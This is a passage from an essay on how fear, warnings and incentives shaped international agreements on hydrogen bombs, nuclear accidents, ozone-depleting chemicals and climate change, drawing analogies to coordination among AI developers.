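The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of the American program, asked its scientific advisers. Eight of them met in October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and none supported a crash program to build the Super. Six wrote that it should never be built because it might become a means of genocide. They also thought competition with the Soviet Union was no reason to build it, because doing so would not deter the Soviets from building one and the United States could already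 retaliate with its atomic bombs.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed that all nations pledge not to develop the weapon. The pledge needed no inspectors, so it avoided the problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan. A country could hardly finish a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test from outside. If somebody broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic stockpile. In terms of the worked game, Fermi and Rabi thought that pacing while the other side raced would be much less damaging than people feared.

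The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. They told Truman that the United States would be in an intolerable position if an enemy had the weapon and Americans did not. On January 31, 1950, Truman met three senior officials for a few minutes and asked whether the Russians could build it. When they said yes, he said he had no choice.

The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, argued in a 1982 essay that Truman had missed a chance to stop the weapon. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet one, doubted this, writing in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity and gone ahead. His account suggests that American restraint alone would not have stopped the Soviet program, but it leaves open how Moscow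 would have answered a joint pledge, since Washington never offered one.

Everyone in this dispute knew what the weapon could do. They disagreed about the Soviet Union and about how much protection the existing bombs gave.

| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | about 2,400 | 200 |
| 1962 | about 25,500 | about 3,300 |
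| 1968 | about 29,600 | about 9,400 |

The American numbers come from declassified government counts, and the Soviet ones are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who have tracked nuclear arsenals for many years.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe and provokes it to respond in kind. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis, who gave the idea its best-known form, identified two conditions that make the problem worse. One is that attacking is easier than defending, so waiting is dangerous. The other is that preparations for defense look the same as preparations for attack, so a peaceful state cannot show that it is peaceful.

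The early atomic bomb met both conditions. No city could be defended against it, and a surprise attack on a few airfields might have destroyed a small arsenal before its owner could use it. Gromyko called atomic bombs "weapons of aggression" by their very nature. Military preparations were also hard to tell from peaceful ones because, as Truman, Attlee and King had pointed out, military and industrial uses of atomic energy relied largely on the same processes. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan was an ingenious attempt to remove this second condition by making any national plant of the dangerous kind illegal, but it could do nothing about the first while one side kept its bombs.

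American officials also saw the bomb as a defensive weapon. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, notes that the United States would not give up the bomb without adequate controls because it was rapidly demobilizing its army and feared the Soviet troops in Europe. Soviet leaders saw this decision as a plan to keep the United States the only nuclear power.

This account holds only if both sides mainly wanted to be safe. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, takes seriously the possibility that one of them did not. Traditional historians see an expansionist Soviet Union that would have taken any concession and asked for more. Maxim Litvinov, a veteran Soviet diplomat, privately said much the same to an American correspondent in 1946. Revisionist historians instead describe a United States that would accept nothing short of dominance.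 Jervis points out that behavior alone cannot settle the matter, because a frightened state and a greedy one may build the same weapons.

He also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but cannot get it, for example because each feels safe only when it is stronger than the other. In that case, knowing more about each other's motives would not help. The evidence on Stalin fits this version better than it fits a simple misunderstanding.

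In the 1978 article, Jervis argued that nuclear weapons could eventually ease the dilemma. Neither side could protect its cities, but if enough of a side's weapons could survive a first strike, the attacker would be destroyed in turn, and attacking would lose its advantage. Missiles in submarines were especially reassuring because they were hard to find and, at the time, not accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles. This safety required both sides to keep their weapons, so fear of the bomb could discourage its use without reducing the number built.

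### What had changed after Cuba

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and war seemed close for a week before Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later said the chance of war had been between one in three and even.

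Three agreements followed. In June 1963 the two governments set up a direct communications link, the hotline, because messages during the crisis had taken hours to arrive. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection of their civilian nuclear plants. The countries that had them promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

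Fear clearly contributed to the first two. Talks on a test ban had dragged on since 1958, and the treaty came within ten months of the crisis. But leaders had feared nuclear war since 1945 without agreeing on much. The crisis may have helped more by showing Kennedy and Khrushchev that each was looking for a way out than by frightening them. In an assurance game, evidence that the other side wants to stop matters more than further evidence of the danger. Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev on October 28, 1962, that they might now make real progress on disarmament, and named a test ban and the spread of nuclear weapons as priorities.

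Verification had improved too, and it largely determined what the treaty covered. Each side could detect most above-ground tests from outside the other's territory, using air samples and instruments, but small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. So the treaty banned all tests except those underground. Fermi and Rabi had relied on the same kind of outside detection in 1949.

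Parity explains less about the 1963 test ban, since the United States still had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The important change was that the Soviet Union now had enough to retaliate. A ban in 1946 would have left it without ever having built a bomb, while the United States already knew how. By 1963 it could accept limits without accepting permanent inferiority. Rough equality mattered more for the 1972 agreements, which capped the number of missile launchers and relied on satellites to count them.

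The treaties also required relatively little of the two main rivals. Both countries carried out most of their nuclear tests after 1963, underground. The test ban also appealed to them because it ended most of the radioactive fallout that was alarming their citizens. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained other countries, which both superpowers had good reason to want, particularly after China tested a bomb in 1964. It set no limit on their own arsenals, and the Soviet one kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 40,000 warheads.

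## Chernobyl and the ozone layer: alarms that led to treaties

The nuclear test ban came 18 years after Hiroshima. Two alarms in the 1980s led to binding agreements much faster. Governments adopted two conventions within five months of the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986. Twenty-eight months after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer, governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy ozone. Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute, cites Chernobyl to argue that lasting international rules seldom come from foresight alone and that an AI crisis might break the current deadlock.

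### From a Swedish alarm to two conventions

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday, April 26, and Moscow told no other government. On Monday morning, radiation monitors at the gate of Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant went off as employees were leaving. Engineers searched the plant's reactors for a leak and found none.

Sweden's defense researchers ran a network of air filters built to check compliance with nuclear test bans. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes how they used it that day. The researchers heard about Forsmark at 12:15 and analyzed the latest filter from Stockholm. The mix of radioactive substances on it showed that a reactor accident had happened somewhere. They used wind data to trace the air back to the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. they had ruled out every Swedish reactor and listed five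 possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

According to Time, Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything was wrong, before a Moscow newsreader read a four-sentence statement at 9 p.m. By then Finland and Denmark had also confirmed higher radiation. Few events have come closer to a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, because governments were measuring the fallout on their own soil and each knew that its neighbors were too.

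On May 21, 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that it isn't diverted to weapons, ordered work on two treaties. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Vienna from July 21 to August 15 and agreed on both texts by consensus. The agency's members adopted the treaties on September 26. The first took effect a month later and the second in February 1987.

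### Drafts that were already on the shelf

The experts could work from model agreements on emergency assistance, which the agency had given its members as early as 1967, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1986). From 1981 to 1984 the United States tried and failed to persuade other countries to negotiate a global convention on responding to nuclear accidents. Chatham House blames Cold War tensions for the earlier deadlock. *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office, gives more specific reasons: many countries thought a convention would intrude on domestic matters such as safety regulation, and some were content with voluntary guidelines.

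The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) listed what a country should tell its neighbors after an accident, including the facility involved, the time and nature of the accident, the characteristics of the release and the weather. The 1986 convention on notification contains almost the same list. It also copies the guidelines' threshold, under which countries report a release that could be "of radiological safety significance" abroad. Soviet experts had attended the meetings that produced the guidelines, but the Soviet government ignored the guidelines after the Chernobyl accident. Chernobyl therefore did more to convince governments that the duty to report had to be binding than to change their views on what to report.

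The agency also gave the two Cold War blocs a place to meet. The Soviet Union was already a member, and in August 1986 its experts gave a detailed account of the accident in Vienna. Creating a new forum that both sides trusted would probably have taken much longer than five months.

### Warning the neighbors, but not inspecting the reactors

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a country to warn others "forthwith" of an accident that may send significant radiation across a border, and then to supply the data they need to protect people. Under the second treaty, summarized in the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, countries tell the agency what experts and equipment they could offer, but each still decides whether to help when asked.

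Even the duty to warn has gaps. France and Italy complained that a country could judge its own radioactive release insignificant and stay silent, which would allow the same delay as at Chernobyl. American officials replied that a numerical threshold would require instant calculations from poor data. The countries with nuclear weapons also kept accidents involving those weapons out of the binding terms, but promised to report them voluntarily.

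Neither convention limits how anyone builds or runs a reactor. Austria, Finland and West Germany wanted mandatory safety standards, backed by inspections. In September the IAEA circulated a draft resolution from Austria asking all countries to examine binding standards for existing and new plants. The United States objected that such standards would settle at the "lowest common denominator", and many other members considered inspections an infringement of sovereignty. Owners had invested billions of dollars in 396 power reactors across 26 countries. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986) reaffirmed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own plants. Governments adopted a Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, but it relies on members reviewing each other's national reports and does not require inspections.

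After Chernobyl, governments agreed to warn one another of accidents but refused to let outsiders regulate their reactors. Giving a warning takes little effort, and any country might be downwind of the next accident. Secrecy had also lost most of its usefulness, since the Swedish filters had shown that a large release would not stay secret for long. Binding standards, however, could have forced governments to rebuild or close expensive plants.

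### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Seven years before Chernobyl, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, but around 140,000 people fled. The United States tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Other governments studied the accident without seeking a treaty.

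The accident still led the IAEA to pay more attention to how plants were run. In 1982 the agency created a program to send teams of experienced operators to review plants whose governments invited them, and the first team went out in 1983. GAO reports that after Chernobyl, IAEA officials and some members proposed doubling these reviews. In 1989, reactor operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, modeled on the American industry's inspection body.

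The Fukushima disaster in March 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. Everybody knew where the radiation came from, and the IAEA had 25 more years of experience. That September, its members adopted a non-binding action plan. Switzerland then proposed amending the 1994 convention to require countries to upgrade old reactors toward the safety level of new ones. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration. The response may have been weaker because most of the fallout landed in the Pacific, so other countries suffered less than in 1986. The cost of upgrading old plants may also explain it, and we can't separate the two explanations using this case.

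### The ozone layer before and after the hole

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened the layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

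American consumers began avoiding CFC sprays before anyone had observed a loss of ozone, and the United States banned most of them in 1978, as did a few other countries. Replacing CFCs in sprays was easy because other propellants were available and often cheaper. Refrigeration, insulating foam and electronics cleaning were harder to change, and the industry resisted restrictions on those uses for a decade. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if science showed them to be a health hazard, but maintained that it had not. Changes in the forecasts gave skeptics some help. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, more than 16% in 1979 and between 2% and 4% in 1984.

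In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station in Antarctica had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. On September 16, 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by 1999.

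### How the Montreal Protocol changed incentives

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the protocol worked because it reduced what countries could gain by staying out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members and, in time, could not sell CFCs to them or import their products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty therefore lost more trade each time another country joined. The restrictions also gave manufacturers less reason to move their factories to countries without limits. In the worked game, this corresponds to lowering the payoff from racing while others pace. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no early member risked cutting back alone.

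Poorer countries had used few CFCs and expected to need many more refrigerators. The 1987 text allowed them ten extra years, which did not satisfy China or India. At a 1990 meeting in London, members created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs. They set aside $160 million for its first three years, with $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The members could also tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. A two-thirds majority could vote for faster cuts to chemicals the treaty already covered, and the decision bound every member, including those who had voted against it. The members agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000, and two years later they moved the date for richer countries to 1996. Adding new chemicals still required an amendment that each country had to ratify. The 2016 Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons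 (HFCs), substitutes for CFCs that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Chatham House notes that a complete American-led draft of the amendment had been ready for years before it won enough support.

Every UN member has now ratified the protocol, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 98%.

### Did the substitutes come first?

According to a popular account, DuPont had profitable substitutes for CFCs ready and so welcomed a treaty that would force its customers to buy them. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe's 1997 article *There's Money in the Air* defends a careful version of this account, attributing the company's change of position largely to its commercial interests. DuPont could expect to do well in a market for more expensive chemicals, and CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales.

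The dates don't fit the popular account well. DuPont looked for CFC substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if there were a market. In March 1988, six months after the Montreal meeting, its chairman still told senators that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts. The first large plants making HFC-134a, which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners, opened around the end of 1990. In January 1988, AT&T announced a solvent derived from citrus fruit for cleaning electronics, a use in which many manufacturers had thought CFCs irreplaceable.

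Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives the treaty much of the credit for these advances, because it guaranteed a market for substitutes and brought engineers from competing companies together to assess them. The evidence supports him on the development of finished products. But chemists already knew of promising compounds in 1987, and governments had reason to think that the cuts would be affordable. Some confidence that a substitute would come was enough for them to sign.

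The expected benefits also far exceeded the costs. The US government estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion if other countries took part, or $1.4 trillion if it acted alone, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses these estimates in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The United States, the largest user of CFCs, was therefore in the version of the worked game in which pacing is the better choice whatever the others do.

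### Did the ozone hole drive the negotiators?

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, insists in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole did not drive the Montreal Protocol. The talks began before the discovery, and the delegates based their limits on models of gradual worldwide ozone loss. They set the hole aside because scientists could not yet explain it. Some suspected chlorine from CFCs, while others blamed air currents or the solar cycle. Research aircraft flying from Chile gathered strong evidence that chlorine was the cause in the same weeks as the Montreal meeting, but scientists did not announce it until September 30, 1987, two weeks after the signing.

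Karen Litfin, a political scientist, doubts that delegates could ignore something they had all seen on television. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994) she argues that the hole made sudden, unforeseen damage believable and so strengthened the case for acting before the science was complete. Either claim about the delegates' thinking is hard to test, but later decisions give firmer evidence of the hole's influence. In March 1988 an international panel linked the hole to CFCs and reported ozone losses over the populated north as well. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and the London meeting turned the 50% cut into a complete ban. The hole probably did more to strengthen the treaty than to create it.

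### How much the alarms explain

Writers who compare such cases with AI in mind have suggested that a warning shot leads to an international agreement when five conditions hold: an institution can draft the agreement, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and a remedy is ready to use.

Two comparisons within the nuclear history test parts of this list better than the list of famous disasters does. In the first, the IAEA and the proposed remedy hardly changed between 1984 and 1986, yet governments adopted by consensus a convention that many of them had considered unnecessary. That is good evidence that Chernobyl mattered, although Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival as Soviet leader in 1985 may have helped. The second compares two remedies proposed after the same accident: governments accepted a cheap duty to warn but rejected costly reactor standards.

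A clear cause seems less essential, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. Scientists did have an accepted theory of how CFCs destroy ozone, which may have been enough. The condition that interests align explains little unless someone can establish those interests before the outcome, because the usual evidence that they aligned is a signed treaty.

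With five conditions and only a handful of cases, almost any pattern will fit. Writers also tend to choose disasters that people remember, often because a treaty followed. They then set the conditions knowing how each case ended. Treaties also don't always need a disaster. Governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 without a catastrophe in Antarctica or in space.

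## Climate change: broad agreement and slow action

Governments soon tried the ozone approach on greenhouse gases. In 1992 they adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which, like the Vienna Convention on ozone, set a goal and left the limits for later. Nearly every country has joined, yet emissions reached a record in 2024 and barely changed in 2025.

Researchers have separately studied three possible causes of the slow action on climate change. A country that cuts emissions on its own usually pays more than it gains. People underestimate how many others want action. And nobody knows how much warming would set off an abrupt catastrophe.

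### From the 1992 convention to Antalya

The convention's members agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not define the word. They made this commitment publicly and to one another, so by 1992 governments had something close to common knowledge that a danger existed.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets, which required industrialized countries to bring their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, from 2008 to 2012. Poorer countries, including China and India, had no targets. Five months before the final talks, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced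 in 2011 that it would withdraw.

Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in a 2016 review that all 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol had complied, although nine needed to buy emission credits from abroad. But much of their total cut in emissions came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc, which had begun before the protocol was drafted. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

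At Copenhagen in 2009, governments settled on the goal of keeping warming below 2°C. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, point out that scientists had not identified 2°C as the danger threshold, and that negotiators were discussing 1.5°C a year later. The Paris Agreement of 2015 contains both numbers. Each country chooses its own pledge under the agreement, is expected to strengthen it every five years, and faces no penalty for missing it. These terms brought in countries that had refused targets at Kyoto, but nothing ensured that the pledges would add up to the goal.

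Countries' pledges to cut emissions fall far short of the 1.5°C target. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the latest estimates from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. UNEP now considers it impossible to avoid passing 1.5°C by a significant margin, so it compares the pledges with the emissions path that would exceed 1.5°C by the least.

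| Cut in world emissions from the 2025 level | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |
| Expected if countries keep all their latest pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |

The world would warm by about 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, and by about 2.6°C if countries fully met their pledges. The gap between pledges and policies appeared to narrow in 2026, but largely because the United States had left the Paris Agreement and UNEP stopped counting its pledge.

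In November 2026 governments met in Antalya, Türkiye, and negotiated for almost 50 hours past the deadline without agreeing on an overall statement. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the last draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C. The governments argued over whether to repeat a 2023 commitment to move away from fossil fuels, over money for poorer countries, and over carbon capture, which critics feared would excuse more drilling and mining. Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports that they did adopt 46 narrower decisions on matters such as carbon markets and adaptation. Most of the governments disagreed about what to do and who should pay for it, rather than about whether climate change is dangerous. The large exception is the United States, whose president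 has called climate change a hoax.

### Costs at home, benefits everywhere

UNEP estimates that five years of the world's carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. A country that produces 1% of those emissions would therefore lower peak warming by about 0.001°C if it stopped emitting for five years. Its citizens would pay for this immediately, while most of the benefit would go to foreigners and to people not yet born. Each country can want all the others to cut their emissions and still gain by not cutting its own.

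The US government expected the Montreal Protocol on ozone to repay its cost many times over, even if the United States acted alone. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein compares this with a 2000 estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Much of the research since then puts climate damage higher, but the estimate shows how an American official could accept the science, know that everyone else accepted it, and still oppose the treaty.

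Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger dispute that free riding between countries explains slow action on climate change. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), they argue that governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and that the decisive conflicts are within countries, between those who would lose from a policy and those who would gain. Both explanations predict slow action where fossil fuel industries are strong, so it is hard to tell them apart by looking at who acted. Either could explain why people who understood the danger, and knew that others did too, did not act.

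### What people believe about one another

Some evidence on climate change supports the fire-alarm view. Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated* is an interview with Peter Andre and colleagues, who published a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2024. Interviewers asked whether people would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 69% said yes. When asked how many out of 100 others in their country would be willing, people guessed 43 on average, and the average guess was too low in every country. On a separate question, 89% wanted their government to do more.

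Americans make the same mistake about particular policies. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) asked 6,119 adults to estimate national support for four policies and compared their answers with polls that used the same wording. A carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with the money returned through tax breaks, had 67% support, but the average estimate was 37%. Building wind and solar plants on public land had 80% support, and the average estimate was 43%. Between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low on each question. Even Democrats thought supporters were a minority, and people judged opinion in their own state no better than national opinion.

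This is pluralistic ignorance on a very large scale. Sparkman told Princeton University (2022) that supporters who think they are outnumbered may conclude they can do little in a democracy except persuade their friends.

The true gap may be smaller than the measured one. Saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying, and respondents who guessed 43 out of 100 may have been picturing people who would actually pay. In an American check on the 1% question, people who said yes gave 43% more to a climate charity, so the answer is informative, but it is not the same as paying every month. Andre and colleagues caution that their results do not show support for any specific policy. More than 56% of Washington State voters rejected carbon pricing in both 2016 and 2018, although in 2024 the state's voters chose to keep a cap-and-trade law that the legislature had passed in the meantime.

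Guesswork also distorts the estimates. People who have no idea tend to answer 50%, which makes any very popular view look underestimated. Many of the American answers clustered around 50%, but others clustered around 25%, which such guessing doesn't explain.

### Telling people the truth

In the 125-country survey, people whose guess of the share of others willing to pay was one percentage point higher were 0.46 points more likely to be willing themselves. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting the whole 26-point error would raise the share of the world's people who are willing by about 12 percentage points. But willingness may instead affect the guess, because people tend to assume that others resemble them, and only an experiment can separate the two explanations. Consistent with the second, Sparkman and colleagues found that Republicans, who support climate policies less than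 Democrats do, also gave lower estimates of others' support.

In *Climate of Silence* (2016), Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim corrected students' mistaken beliefs about their peers, and those who were concerned about climate change became more willing to discuss it. The concerned students who had thought they were in the minority expected to look less competent if they raised the subject, which is close to the embarrassment Yudkowsky had in mind. Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley (2019) found that people who revised their beliefs about others' views became more supportive of climate policy. In a separate experiment with about 8,000 Americans, Andre and colleagues told some participants how many of their compatriots try to fight global warming or think that people should. Both messages increased support for climate policies, but they raised donations to a climate charity by less than a tenth.

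Larger tests have been less encouraging. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tried eleven short interventions, one of which corrected pluralistic ignorance, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. To measure real effort, they let participants have trees planted by completing pages of a tedious number task. None of the interventions made people complete more pages, and several made them complete fewer. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6%.

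Politicians' misperceptions may be even harder to correct. Sparkman and colleagues cite research finding that many congressional staff members underestimated support for carbon limits in their own districts. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) offered 2,346 American legislators accurate data on what their constituents thought about policy. Only 11% opened it, and those who did were no better at judging their constituents' opinions afterwards.

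The corrections make people more willing to talk and slightly more supportive, but have done little to get them to do anything that takes effort. A defender of the fire-alarm view could fairly answer that none of these experiments created common knowledge. Someone who reads in a private online survey that most people want action has no reason to think their neighbors have read it too. A public correction might do more, but nobody has shown that it would lead people to make more effort.

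### A tipping point that nobody can locate

Parts of the climate system, such as the polar ice sheets, may collapse abruptly once warming passes some threshold. In principle this could help cooperation, since it gives everyone a reason to stop before the threshold. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tests whether it does when people are unsure where the threshold is.

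Their 500 students played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 and could buy up to ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. A cheap chip therefore earned the group €0.50 but returned only half its price to the buyer, which is the incentive problem of ordinary climate policy. The tipping point was a threshold number of chips, and every player lost €15 if the group bought fewer.

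In one version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150. If all ten bought 15 chips, each finished with €12.50, and if nobody bought any, each lost €4. A separate €20 covered any losses. In the other versions, a computerized wheel picked the threshold from a range centered on 150 after everyone had bought their chips.

The width of the range changes what a selfish player should do. Suppose the group is about to buy just enough chips to be safe, and one player considers buying one fewer expensive chip. That would save the player €0.95, which is the chip's price minus the €0.05 it would have paid back.

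- If the threshold is certain, the missing chip causes a loss of €15, so the player buys it.
- If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, the missing chip adds a one-in-ten chance of the loss. That is worth €1.50, and the player still buys it.
- If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, the added chance is one in twenty. That is worth only €0.75, and the player keeps the money.

Cooperation should therefore break down once the range is wider than about 16 chips (15 ÷ 0.95), where the game changes from an assurance game to a prisoner's dilemma. The groups behaved much as this calculation predicts.

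| Threshold | Average chips bought by a group | Groups (of 10) that avoided the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 154 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had a 30–80% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 117 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 113 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77 | 0 for certain; 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

Before buying, every player announced a target for the group and a personal pledge, and all ten saw the announcements. As the range widened, the average pledge rose slightly, from 14.7 chips to 15.8, while the average purchase fell from 15.1 to 7.7. The players in the failing groups had the same instructions, knew what the loss would be and had seen one another promise to prevent it, but they lacked a reason to keep the promise.

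In an earlier experiment, the same two economists found that uncertainty about where the threshold lay affected cooperation, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not.

### Would a warning help?

In a 2025 experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues tested a warning in a similar game. Groups of six contributed over ten rounds, and the threshold for avoiding catastrophe could be anywhere from $0 to $240. After five rounds, some groups learned that the threshold was within 30% of $120, but this had no effect. Groups that learned it was within 10% of $120 contributed more and avoided catastrophe more often, though not reliably.

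A warning may also reveal that a tipping point is closer than people thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this with 750 people in groups of five. Some groups were first told that they needed to contribute around 100 tokens, then learned after half the chances to contribute had gone that the threshold was really around 150. Their contributions rose sharply, but only 28% of these groups reached 150 after a vague warning and 36% after a precise one, compared with 28% of groups that had faced an uncertain threshold of around 150 from the start. Even among groups that knew from the start that they needed exactly 150, only 64% reached it.

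These players knew the odds of where the threshold lay. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that earlier experiments described the threshold with known probabilities, which real negotiators don't have. Hurlstone and colleagues report that cooperation also suffers when players don't know the odds. Without known odds, each side in a real negotiation can believe whatever range for the threshold makes its own restraint seem unnecessary.

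AI developers are in this position. Nobody knows which level of capability would let a system escape human control, so a company that cancels a training run cannot show that the run would have crossed that threshold. This would still be true if an alarm convinced everyone that a threshold exists. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is very uncertain, the parties need penalties that they impose on one another, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

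The result depends on the size of the loss, however. If the loss had been €150 instead of €15, players would have had a selfish reason to contribute for threshold ranges up to about 158 chips wide, which includes the 100–200 range that some groups faced. Human extinction is a far greater loss, relative to what developers would give up by holding back, than €15 was to these students. Developers who expected extinction might therefore hold back even if the threshold were very uncertain. They would still need to trust one another, because contributing nothing remains a stable outcome in this game however large the loss is. The experiment is a better guide to dangers that people regard as serious but survivable.

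### Where clean technology became cheap

The record looks better when compared with where the world was heading. Dawn reports that when governments signed the Paris Agreement, the planet was on course for about 4°C of warming, compared with 2.8°C under the policies of 2025. The European Union's emissions in 2023 were 37% below their 1990 level. The International Renewable Energy Agency calculates that electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90% less in 2024 than in 2010. More than a fifth of the new cars sold worldwide in 2024 were electric or plug-in hybrids. The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) credits the spread of solar panels and electric vehicles in China and Europe for a drop in the forecast from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in one year. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes a third of that drop to changes in UNEP's methods, so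 the credit is somewhat generous.

In the poker-chip game, a chip that cost €0.04 would repay its buyer at once, so players would buy it without a tipping point, a treaty or any trust in one another. Now that solar power is cheap, part of climate policy works the same way. Government support helped make it cheap. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity in the 2000s, and China subsidized the factories, partly because both countries wanted the industry. Neither waited for a worldwide agreement or for people to learn what their neighbors thought.

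The United States followed a similar route. Congress never passed a national carbon tax, but in August 2022 President Biden signed a law with hundreds of billions of dollars in clean-energy subsidies, which had passed the Senate by a single vote. A week later, Sparkman and colleagues published their finding that Americans badly underestimated support for climate policy. In 2025 a new Congress cut many of the subsidies.

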